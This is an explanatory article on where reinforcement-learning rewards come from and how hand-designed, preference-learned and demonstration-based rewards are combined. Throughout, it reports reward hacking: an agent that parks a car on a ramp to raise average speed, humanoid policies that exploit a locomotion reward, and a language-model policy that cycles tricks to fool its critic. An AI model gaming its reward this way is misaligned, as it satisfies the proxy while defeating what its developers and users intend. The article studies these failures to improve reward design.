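# Combining Hand-Designed, Preference-Learned and Demonstration-Based Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

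## What a reward is and the three sources it can come from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving numerical scores, called rewards. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. Engineers use this method to train walking robots, game-playing programs and language models, and in every case somebody has to supply the reward. It can come from rules a person writes, from people's comparisons of different behaviours, or from recordings of an expert doing the task. Each source leaves out information that the others may provide, so designers often build a combined reward, which draws on two or more of them.

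An invented example helps define the terms. A delivery cart, the agent, has to cross a room with a person in it. The state at each moment consists of the cart's position and speed and the person's position. The cart takes an action, such as turning its wheels, and a new state follows. The agent's policy, usually written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The trajectory τ is the record of states and actions from one full attempt, and a segment is a short piece of that record.

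A reward function gives a number r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount on the later ones:

G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives, and lower values of γ give later rewards less weight. The value of a policy, J(π), is its average return, and learning algorithms search for policies with a higher J(π).

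Suppose the cart's reward rule gives 10 for arriving and subtracts 0.5 for each second of travel. Without discounting, a 10-second crossing earns 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5. The rule has no term for the person in the room, though whoever sent the cart presumably cares whether it hits anyone.

### Reward and intent

Here, intent means what the people responsible for the agent want it to do, including the usually large part they have not written down. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) notes that users often understand their own objective only implicitly, and it uses the name "agent alignment problem" for the task of making agents that act on that objective anyway. No program can compute the intent, so training has to use a proxy reward instead. The same holds for language models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes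 the true objective as unobserved during training, which relies on proxies built from human annotations, labels by other AI systems, or programs that check the output.

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores highly on the reward while failing the intent. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal footing. For the sake of theory they write the intent as a second reward function, the true reward. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

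J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, moving from π to π′ raises the reward but makes the actual result worse. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot's reward and the owner's form an unhackable pair, because no change of plan can raise the robot's reward while lowering the number of clean rooms. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, so switching from the second plan to the first raises the reward but leaves the owner with one clean room instead of two.

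So some omissions are harmless in a very small world, where the robot either cleans a room or does not and has only eight possible policies. But Skalse and colleagues proved that when all stochastic policies are allowed, meaning those that may choose actions at random, a proxy and a true reward are always hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant.

This result is weaker than a proof that every practical reward will fail, because one bad pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, and a given training run may never come near that pair. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that one cannot tell from hackability alone whether the trained policy is good, bad or disastrous. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a test closer to what an engineer would want to know. It defines reward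 hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than that of a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The result of the test then depends on the choice of base policy, which seems an acceptable drawback.

### Three ways to get a reward

A hand-designed reward applies rules or formulas specified by a person or, often nowadays, by a language model writing code. The cart's rule is an example, as is the verifiable reward common in language-model training, where a program checks whether an answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests.

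A preference model learns from people's judgements. Raters compare two pieces of behaviour and say which they like better, and a neural network learns to give the preferred one the higher score. Training usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one item is preferred. This approach is attractive because judging behaviour is often easier than producing it, which Leike and colleagues state as an assumption with exceptions. People who could not put a number on a comfortable distance can still recognise a near miss. But the network learns only from what raters could see in the clips they were shown, so its scores for anything else are extrapolations.

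A demonstration reward rises as the agent's behaviour gets closer to recorded expert behaviour, by some measure of distance. If the expert kept well away from a person, the recording shows it, and nobody has to explain why. However, as Leike and colleagues point out, the user must already know roughly how to do the task well, and imitating such a user seldom produces performance far above human level. A better method that the expert never tried earns a low reward, as a mistake would.

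### Hand-designed rewards

Most hand-designed rewards for robots have the same form, a weighted sum of features:

r(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(s, a)

Each feature φᵢ measures one thing about the state and action, and its weight wᵢ sets how strongly and in which direction it affects the reward. The cart's rule has two features, arrival (weight 10) and seconds elapsed (weight −0.5). Real rewards have more terms. The reward in *HORIZON* (2026), a paper on robot locomotion, has 14. It adds 1.25 times a quantity that peaks when the robot moves at the commanded speed, and subtracts 2.0 times the square of its vertical velocity and 5.0 times the squared error in body height. Another term penalizes joint acceleration with a weight of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Weights also have to absorb differences in units, so a tiny weight doesn't necessarily mean that acceleration hardly matters. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning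 into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) uses 19 terms, including a penalty for sliding feet.

Such a reward takes almost no compute to evaluate, so an agent can query it millions of times without a human rater. It always gives the same behaviour the same number, and anyone can read it and see which term rewarded which behaviour. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, choose the linear form partly because it is easy to read and partly because it makes fitting the weights mathematically tractable. They also repeat an older argument that the linear form loses little expressiveness, because a designer can put any curve or threshold inside a feature.

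The weights come mostly from trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way, by repeatedly training an agent, watching it and adjusting the reward. Language models now do part of this work. They write candidate reward functions in Python, test each one in a training run and revise the best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods under equal training budgets and found diminishing returns from further rounds. Its explanation is that most of the generated rewards are again weighted sums, and that later rounds mainly tune the weights.

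The simplest flaw in a reward is a missing feature. An omitted feature effectively has a weight of zero, so the agent will sacrifice any amount of it for a small gain elsewhere. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driving reward that counts progress but omits the passengers' experience, so the car may learn to brake and accelerate hard. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources in which people care about L attributes and the reward covers fewer than L. It derives conditions, which not every task meets, under which optimising such a reward indefinitely drives people's total utility arbitrarily low. Letting people revise the reward as they go improved the outcome in this model.

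Wrong weights are harder to spot because the reward looks complete. Knox and colleagues checked for them in published rewards for autonomous driving by comparing the returns of two trajectories, one in which the car drives well but crashes halfway and one in which it stays parked. Of the nine rewards for which they could calculate this, seven gave the trajectory with the crash a higher return.

For a finer reading they asked how likely success must be before driving earns as much, on average, as staying parked. That probability p solves

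G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

If success is worth 100, parking 0 and a crash −100, then p is one half. This reward seems to penalise crashes heavily, yet it favours driving over parking even if almost half of all trips end in a crash. To tolerate only one crash in 10,000 trips, the penalty would have to be about a million. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American of 16 or 17, although one of them came from a racing video game and should be judged less strictly. Designers keep the penalty low because an unskilled agent facing a huge one may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true level as the driving improves.

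A feature can also measure the wrong thing. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulations (road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game), trained agents on them and tracked the true reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. Bad weights did less harm than one might expect. Of the four rewards with that flaw, one lowered the true reward in the main comparison, and a second did so when training ran longer. Three of the four rewards that captured the goal with the wrong quantities lowered the true reward, as did the only one that measured too small a stretch of road. Nine cases are too few to establish a general rule.

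In the traffic case, the goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge a car smoothly from the ramp onto the highway, while larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp permanently. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the stopped car never completed its commute. Both sizes of network were trained with the same reward, so a designer who tested it only on the small ones would have seen nothing wrong.

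Many designers add rewards for intermediate steps, because a reward given only at the end leaves an untrained agent little to learn from. This is risky when the agent can collect the reward for a step repeatedly. In one of the studies by Booth and colleagues, 30 experts wrote rewards for a small grid world in which an agent must drink before it can eat and should spend as much time as possible fed. If being hungry but not thirsty earns as much reward as being fed, the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. In this toy setting, 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose optimal policy was not the intended one. Booth and colleagues attribute part of the problem to experts scoring how good each state and action seemed, without accounting for the algorithm adding up those scores over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a similar theoretical result, with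 an environment where even a small reward for an intermediate goal makes the optimal policy stay at that goal permanently.

A reward can work well until the environment changes. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued in *Inverse Reward Design* that a written reward is only evidence of what its designer wants, chosen with certain training scenarios in mind, and that an agent should be wary of it in unfamiliar environments.

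Better tools have not removed these failures. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined simulated humanoids on walking and crawling tasks that ship with a hand-designed reward. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of that reward, and the only two raters, both of them authors, judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written controllers, one that hops facing backwards and one that rocks in place, earned about as much, so the flaw is in the reward rather than in the raters' taste or the learning algorithm. In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

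### The cart and its four routes

In the room example, the cart has four options. Option A takes 10 seconds and brushes past the person. Option B takes 14 seconds and stays well clear of the person, as the expert does. In option C, the cart stands still for 20 seconds. Option D, the one people want, takes 11 seconds and also stays well clear, on a route the expert did not know.

| Route | Time | Behaviour | Rule | Preference model | Demonstration reward |
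|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 s | brushes past the person | 5 | −2 | −1.0 |
| B | 14 s | wide berth, the expert's way | 3 | 1 | −0.3 |
| C | 20 s | stands still | −10 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| D | 11 s | wide berth, a new way | 4.5 | 1 | −1.5 |

Alone, the rule picks A, the preference model picks C and the demonstration reward picks B. None picks D. The numbers are invented to show how each source can fail by itself. The preference model picks C because raters disliked seeing the cart near the person, and in C the cart never moves. The demonstration reward measures closeness to the expert's drive, so it ranks D below A, even though A brushes past the person.

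The rule goes wrong because it lacks a feature, and changing the weights cannot fix that. Suppose arrival adds a to the reward and each second subtracts c. The totals are then a − 10c for A, a − 11c for D and a − 14c for B, so D always lies between the other two and can never be the single best option. Adding a penalty to the reward for passing close to the person would make D the best, provided the designer thinks of it and makes it larger than 0.5. With a penalty of 0.3, A still beats D by 4.7 to 4.5.

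## How comparisons and demonstrations are turned into rewards

Preference models and demonstration rewards derive their scores from data instead of hand-set weights. The meaning of these scores depends on how the designer converts the data into a number.

### From comparisons to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made an older idea work with large neural networks. They wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, such as moving a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's. Having a person score every step would take far too much time, because an agent may need thousands of hours of experience. So they trained a network, r̂, to predict people's judgements, and the agent learned from the network's scores.

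Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and learns to raise its total r̂. A program picks pairs of segments from the agent's attempts and shows them to a rater as clips of one or two seconds. The rater chooses the better clip, calls them equally good or says that they cannot be compared. The program drops any pair that the rater cannot compare. The network keeps training on all the comparisons collected so far.

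The network's scores have to become a prediction about the rater, and this is the job of the Bradley–Terry model. Let R₁ be the sum of r̂ over all the steps in clip 1, and R₂ the sum for clip 2. The probability that the rater prefers clip 1 is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Chess ratings work in much the same way, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The preference scores in the cart example can also be read this way. Route B scores 1 and route A scores −2, a difference of 3, so the model predicts that 95% of raters would prefer B to A. Standing still scores 1.5, so the model predicts that 62% would prefer it to B.

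Training then lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gave a low probability to the answer that the rater chose:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ ln P(2 ≻ 1)]

The sum runs over all the labelled pairs. If the rater chose clip 1, then μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0. For a tie, both are one half.

Suppose, for example, that the network gives a total score of 0.5 to a clip of the cart steering clear of the person and 1.0 to a clip of it brushing past. It then predicts that a rater will prefer the clear pass with probability 1/(1 + e^0.5) = 0.38. The rater does prefer it, so the loss is −ln 0.38 = 0.97. To lower the loss, training raises the score of the preferred clip and lowers the other, each in proportion to 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, the probability the network gave to the wrong answer. If the two scores could move freely, a step of size 1 would take them to 1.12 and 0.38, raising the predicted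 probability to 0.68 and cutting the loss to 0.39. A second label of the same kind would move each score by only 0.32, so the updates shrink as the network's predictions agree more closely with the rater.

Training on a comparison of two clips changes weights that are used to score all clips, so the scores of similar clips change too. This let Christiano and colleagues train an agent on 4 million frames of a driving game with about 1,300 labels. A wrong label therefore also affects the scores of clips that nobody compared.

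### What the scores mean

The formula uses only the difference R₁ − R₂, so adding the same amount to both totals changes no prediction, and the zero point is arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift the scores to an average of zero and scale them to a constant spread before passing them to the agent. The choice of zero point is harmless when every attempt lasts equally long, but the cart's attempt ends when it arrives. Adding 1 to the reward for every step would encourage the cart to delay its arrival, while subtracting 1 would encourage it to hurry. These rewards all predict the same preferences between clips of equal length, so such comparisons can't be used to distinguish them.

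The size of a difference does have a meaning, though maybe not the one a designer would expect. Solving the formula for it gives

R₁ − R₂ = ln(P / (1 − P)),

so in a well-fitted model the difference is 0.4 if 60% of raters prefer clip 1, 2.2 if 90% do and 4.6 if 99% do. It depends on how consistently raters choose one clip over the other, whatever is at stake. Say 99% of raters prefer a cart with quiet wheels to one that squeaks, but the near miss in another pair of clips is hard to see and only 60% choose the safer one. The model then puts about 11 times as much distance between quiet and squeaky wheels as between the safe pass and the near miss. Raters can correct this, but only if the program shows them a safe pass with squeaky wheels next to a quiet near miss. The arbitrary scale is also a reason to rescale preference scores before adding them to another reward.

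If all raters agree, the loss keeps falling as the difference between the clips' scores grows, so the difference can grow without limit unless something else restrains it. Christiano and colleagues use regularisation, a penalty on large network weights. They also assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. This keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so no single label can add more than 3 to the loss. Without this assumption, one mistaken label on a pair with a difference of 10 would add about 10 to the loss and strongly affect the scores.

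A label also applies to the whole clip. It constrains the sum of the clip's rewards but doesn't show which step earned them, so the network has to learn that from comparisons of many clips. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Judging single frames would have taken significantly more comparisons to reach the same result.

### What the labels cost and where they fall short

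Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks using human comparisons, with the true reward hidden. With about 700 comparisons per task, these agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours per experiment. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, and the computing cost about $25. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, and one author labelled two of the robot tasks, so these results show only roughly how human labels compare with the true reward.

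More impressively, a simulated hopping robot learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time, though nobody had written a reward for the task. It learned this from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

To measure the effect of human error, Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiments with a scripted teacher, a program that labels each pair using the hidden true reward. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. On Atari, agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer scripted labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the gap came from labeling mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated labels on a few parts of the game. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because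 short clips of that game are confusing.

Human labels can also work better than scripted ones. They did so by a wide margin on a task with a four-legged robot, where raters had instructions to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The original reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

Some things don't show in a clip. The standard rewards for these robot tasks penalise large torques, meaning strong twisting forces at the joints. A rater cannot see a torque, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty from the true reward before making the comparison. This was fair for an experiment, but the owner of a real robot that wears out its motors would still want the penalty and would have to get it from another source.

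The most important weakness for training is that the agent changes while the labels stay the same. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning, the network learned only part of the true reward, because the early clips showed only what an unskilled agent does. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Collecting labels throughout training reduces the problem but requires raters to be available for as long as the agent is learning. Even then, the agent may find behaviour that scores well only because no rater has seen anything like it.

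### Measuring the distance to an expert

A demonstration reward needs a measure of distance instead of judgements. The most literal choice is to track the recording. At each moment t, the program compares the agent's pose with the expert's pose at the same moment and pays more for a smaller error, for example

r_t = exp(−2d_t²),

where d_t is the distance in metres between the cart and the place where the expert's cart was at time t. An error of half a metre earns 0.61, and an error of 2 metres earns 0.0003. Far from the recording the reward is almost flat, so there is little to guide the cart back. A cart that follows the right line one second late also has an error at nearly every step. Measuring the distance to the nearest point on the expert's path removes the problem with timing, but then a cart that parks on the path has no error at all. And neither version has a term for the person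 in the room. If the person stands somewhere else today, the reward still pays for yesterday's line.

Comparing averages is less rigid. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe a method that Abbeel and Ng proposed in 2004. The designer picks features, as for a hand-designed reward, but leaves the weights open. The program works out the average total of each feature for the expert and for the agent, and the distance between them is the length of the difference:

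distance = ‖ average features of the expert − average features of the agent ‖

The cart's behaviour can be described by two features, seconds elapsed and seconds spent within a metre of the person. The expert averages 14 and 0, and an agent on route A averages 10 and, say, 2. The difference, (4, −2), has length 4.47. Dividing the difference by its length gives the reward weights that put the expert as far ahead of the agent as possible, 0.89 for each second elapsed and −0.45 for each second near the person.

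This reward favours a slow cart only because the expert was slower than the agent. A cart that fully optimised it would stand still for 20 seconds and score 17.9, while the expert's route scores 12.5. The program therefore has to recompute the weights as the policy changes. Once the cart is slower than the expert, the weight on time turns negative.

An agent can also match the expert's average while behaving differently. If it takes 10 seconds in half its crossings and 18 in the other half, it matches the expert's average of 14 seconds. The method can match only the features that the designer chose, and Ho and Ermon note that it generally fails to reproduce the expert's behavior unless those features are very carefully designed. In their tests, it came close to the expert on three simple control tasks but did worse than choosing actions at random on a four-legged robot.

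### Training a network to spot the expert

Ho and Ermon got rid of the chosen features. In their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second neural network called the discriminator learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent earns reward when the discriminator takes it for the expert. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes this kind of training as a loop of three steps:

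1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the program stores the states and actions.
2. The discriminator trains on the stored pairs of state and action together with the expert's.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy, with a reward computed from the discriminator's output.

Under the labelling in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), expert pairs count as 1 and the agent's as 0, so the output D(s, a) estimates the probability that a pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon's own formulas have it the other way round.) The discriminator minimises

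−E_expert[ln D(s, a)] − E_agent[ln(1 − D(s, a))],

where E stands for the average over the expert's or the agent's pairs. This is again a cross-entropy loss, except that the label now records who acted instead of which clip a person liked. A common choice of reward is −ln(1 − D). A pair with D = 0.1 then earns 0.11, one with D = 0.5 earns 0.69 and one with D = 0.9 earns 2.30.

If p_E and p_A are the frequencies with which the expert and the agent produce a given pair, the best possible discriminator outputs

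D = p_E / (p_E + p_A).

When the agent does everything exactly as often as the expert, D is one half everywhere and every pair earns 0.69. The agent has then succeeded, but a reward that is the same for every action would be of little use for training a new agent from scratch. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully class GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, because GAIL does not recover a reward function.

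Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, on a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 1. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always scored at least 0.7, whatever the number of demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every dataset they tried, while behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's action in each state, never scored above 0.6. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a simple reaching task. Although GAIL needs little expert data, it needed about as many interactions with the simulator as it had taken to train the experts. The experts were programs trained on the true reward, so these results are weak evidence of how well GAIL would learn from people, who are less consistent.

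Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), by Fu, Luo and Levine, is a variant meant to leave a usable reward behind. It learns an explicit score f(s, a) as part of the discriminator. As Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-AIRL*, write it, the policy learns to maximise

f(s, a) − ln π(a | s).

The second term rewards the agent for varying its choices. In a task with a single step, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(f). So if the expert goes left nine times as often as right, the agent matches this only when f is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 higher for left. The score f therefore still ranks the actions once the agent behaves like the expert. The difference in f between two actions is the logarithm of their odds, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and it has the same limitation. A habit that the expert follows consistently gets a large score even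 if it makes no difference to the task.

A learned score can still be a poor reward. Silue and colleagues trained AIRL on a database of more than a million states and actions from two-player limit hold'em poker, then used the learned score as the only reward for a new agent. Against an agent trained on the game's real payoffs, the new agent lost 693 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the game's two forced bets) per hand. Professionals consider a margin of 50 thousandths meaningful. The database contained no folds, one of the most important actions in the game, because players who fold never reveal their cards. The missing folds cannot fully explain the loss, because a hybrid version trained on the same database won 96 thousandths per hand. The hybrid also trains the policy to copy the expert's actions directly, adds random noise to the policy's actions during training, and can fit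 the score to true rewards where they are known.

### Moving earth

Training an agent and a discriminator against each other can be unstable and sensitive to settings. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (PWIL; Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) avoids the discriminator and returns to a fixed distance, using the Wasserstein distance from optimal transport. If each of the agent's state-action pairs is a pile of dirt and each of the expert's is a hole, the Wasserstein distance is the least work, measured as weight times distance moved, needed to put all the dirt into the holes.

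In a small example, the only measurement at each moment is the cart's distance from the person. The expert was at 1 metre and at 4 metres. The agent is first at 3 metres, then at 6. Each moment has a weight of one half. The matching with the smallest average distance pairs 3 with 1 and 6 with 4, so the Wasserstein distance is ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2.

Finding the matching with the smallest total distance requires the whole trajectory, so the agent would have to wait until the end for its reward. PWIL instead matches each agent step, as it happens, to the nearest unmatched expert step. Suppose the agent visits 3 and then 6, and the expert's steps are at 1 and 4. PWIL matches 3 to 4, at a distance of 1, which leaves 6 to be matched to 1, at a distance of 5. With each match weighted by ½, the total is ½ × 1 + ½ × 5 = 3. This greedy total can never be lower than the true distance, so making it small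 also makes the true distance small.

The reward at each step falls as that step's cost rises. In the experiments, the reward was 5·exp(−5x), where x is the cost after scaling for the length of the task and the number of quantities measured. A scaled cost of 0.1 gives a reward of 3.0, and a scaled cost of 1 gives 0.03. Once a point on the expert's path has been fully matched, it is no longer available, so a cart cannot keep earning reward by parking there, as it could with plain path tracking.

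Dadashi and colleagues compared PWIL with a later relative of GAIL on six simulated tasks. PWIL's final score was higher on four, about the same on one and lower on the reaching task. It was the first method to make the simulated humanoid run from a single demonstration, and it used only one in 20 of that demonstration's steps. The GAIL relative needed less practice on three of the tasks, though Dadashi and colleagues note that tuning such a method takes many extra runs.

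Without the discriminator, somebody has to choose the distance. For the locomotion tasks, Dadashi and colleagues used straight-line distance, after dividing each quantity by how much it varied in the demonstrations. This hand-designed choice is a sensible default, but it gives a large influence to any quantity that the expert kept nearly constant, whether or not that quantity matters.

### Expert answers for language models

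Straight-line distance makes little sense for text, since two good answers to a question may hardly have a word in common. Methods for language models learn to compare answers instead. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, do this with the Bradley–Terry model and no raters. For a prompt x with an expert answer y, the current model writes its own answer y′, and the reward model trains as though a person had preferred the expert's:

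loss = −ln [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))]

They then train the language model on this reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point, and repeat the process with new answers. The expert is always labeled as better, which is a reasonable guess early on but becomes less accurate as the model improves.

In a summarisation test, a model with 1 billion parameters first learned from the expert's summaries by ordinary fine-tuning. Its summaries then won 24% of comparisons against the expert's, with another language model as the judge. After training on the learned reward, they won 33%. The expert was a model with 6.9 billion parameters that had already been trained on human preferences, so people's comparisons did influence the result indirectly.

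A second test used a dialogue dataset and a model with 7 billion parameters. The model's average score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, rose from 5.37 to 6.60. Zeng and colleagues also tested the reward model on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Its average accuracy rose from 56% to 70%, but its accuracy on safety questions fell from 62% to 49%, about the level of guessing. One possible reason is that ordinary dialogues contain few dangerous requests, so the expert answers rarely showed when to refuse.

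Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, have the judge reason before it decides. Their method, RARO, uses one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reasons through a question and writes an answer. As the critic, or judge, it sees the question with the policy's answer and an expert's answer, then picks the expert's or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount in between for a tie. The policy receives 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and some reward for a tie. Reinforcement learning then updates the model in both roles at once.

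Showing the critic a single answer at a time worked less well. As the policy approaches the expert, such a critic becomes only slightly better than chance, which makes the reward very noisy. The tie option addresses the same problem. If the critic's reward for a tie is 0.55, one of the values that Cai and colleagues tried, it should pick an answer as the expert's only when the probability of being right is above 55%.

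The policy also cycled through a set of tricks that fooled the critic. Cai and colleagues therefore keep all past answers and draw half of the critic's training pairs from them, so that the critic continues to train on old tricks. Without the stored answers, a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 41.3% to 35.4% accuracy on mathematics problems.

The main results compare RARO with ordinary fine-tuning on the same expert answers and with reinforcement learning on a verifiable reward. Countdown is a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, and DeepMath is a collection of general math problems. The poetry figure is the share of poems that GPT-5 preferred to the expert's.

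| Task and model size | Before training | Fine-tuning | RARO | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

RARO achieved about 94% of the verifiable reward's gain over the untrained model on Countdown, and about 60% on DeepMath. So the verifiable reward is still better where a program can check the answer. Cai and colleagues also report that RARO needed more training than the verifiable reward to reach a similar level on Countdown. The evidence is weaker for poetry, the case RARO was built for, because only another language model judged the poems and the rewards went up and down during training. It is also hard to tell what the critic is rewarding, since it may reward very different answers at different points in training.

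### What imitation leaves out

A demonstration reward encourages the agent to copy the expert's mistakes as well as the expert's skill. Suppose the expert scrapes the doorframe in one crossing out of ten. If the agent never does, p_A is zero for the scrape and a good discriminator gives a D close to 1. At D = 0.95 the reward for the scrape is 3.0, compared with 0.69 for behaviour that the agent and the expert share. The agent therefore gets extra reward for scraping the doorframe until it does so as often as the expert.

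Demonstrations also cover few situations, because experts seldom get into trouble and so seldom show how to get out of it. Ho and Ermon point out that matching a finite set of recordings exactly would force the agent to avoid everything the expert happened not to do. A discriminator generalises beyond the recordings to some extent. But if it can distinguish the agent from the expert with near certainty in unfamiliar states, a small error and a disaster both receive almost no reward.

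Finally, the reward is highest when the agent is indistinguishable from the expert. This limits quality only loosely, as GPT-5's preference for a quarter of RARO's poems over the expert's suggests. Dadashi and colleagues also cite work in which agents recovered near-optimal behaviour from imperfect demonstrations by inferring what the expert was trying to achieve. But when the reward depends only on closeness to the expert, an improvement can lower it, as the cart's route D does. RARO's critic is rewarded for detecting any difference from the expert, including one that makes an answer unusually good.

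Hand-designed rewards don't have this ceiling and, unlike the preference model, don't depend on what raters can see, but they have the gaps described earlier. The three sources compare roughly as follows.

| | Hand-designed reward | Preference model | Demonstration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Designer's time over many rounds of trial and error; almost nothing per use | Hundreds to thousands of comparisons per task, ideally spread over the whole of training | Sometimes a single recording, but somebody must be able to do the task; often a lot of practice for the agent |
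| Coverage | Every state, but only the features somebody included | Behaviour similar to the clips that raters compared | States that the expert visited, and those close to them |
| What it can express | Anything a program can measure, with exact trade-offs | Anything people can recognise in a clip; differences reflect how consistently they choose, not how much is at stake | Anything visible in the recorded behaviour, including manner and habits, without the reasons for it |
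| Under strong optimisation | The agent sacrifices whatever the reward omits | The agent moves into behaviour that no rater has judged, where high scores may be errors | With a fixed distance, the agent approaches the expert and copies the mistakes too; with a learned judge, it may find tricks that fool the judge |

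## Adding the signals together: weights, scales and shaping

The simplest combined reward is a weighted sum of the three signals:

r = w₁ · r_rule + w₂ · r_preference + w₃ · r_demonstration

The weights have to account for differences in units, as they do for the features inside a hand-designed reward. There is no natural way to convert a preference score or a distance from an expert's behavior into the points a rule assigns, so someone has to choose the conversion.

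The table gives the cart's four routes again, first with all three weights at 1 and then with one weight changed at a time.

| Route | Rule | Preference | Demonstration | Equal weights | Preference × 0.25 | Preference × 40 | Demonstration × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, brushes past | 5 | −2 | −1.0 | 2.0 | **3.5** | −76.0 | 1.0 |
| B, expert's way | 3 | 1 | −0.3 | 3.7 | 2.95 | 42.7 | **3.4** |
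| C, stands still | −10 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −11.0 | −12.1 | **47.5** | −13.5 |
| D, new way | 4.5 | 1 | −1.5 | **4.0** | 3.25 | 43.0 | 2.5 |

With equal weights, D, the route people want, has the highest total, although none of the three signals ranks it first alone. The preference score keeps A from coming first, and the rule does the same for C. But D beats B by only 0.3, and each of the changed weights puts a different route first.

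These changes are easy to make by accident. Measuring the distance to the expert in half-metres instead of metres doubles the demonstration score. If the designer intended one preference score for the whole route but the program adds that score at each of 40 time steps, it counts 40 times.

With the other weights at 1, D wins for any preference weight between one third and 31, a range of almost a hundredfold, and for any demonstration weight below 1.25. Setting the demonstration weight to zero would increase D's lead over B from 0.3 to 1.5. So in this example the demonstration reward only does harm, because the rule and the raters already cover what matters. It would be useful if the raters' clips had not included the person.

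### Putting the signals on one scale

A common remedy is to standardise each signal, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread:

z = (r − mean) / standard deviation

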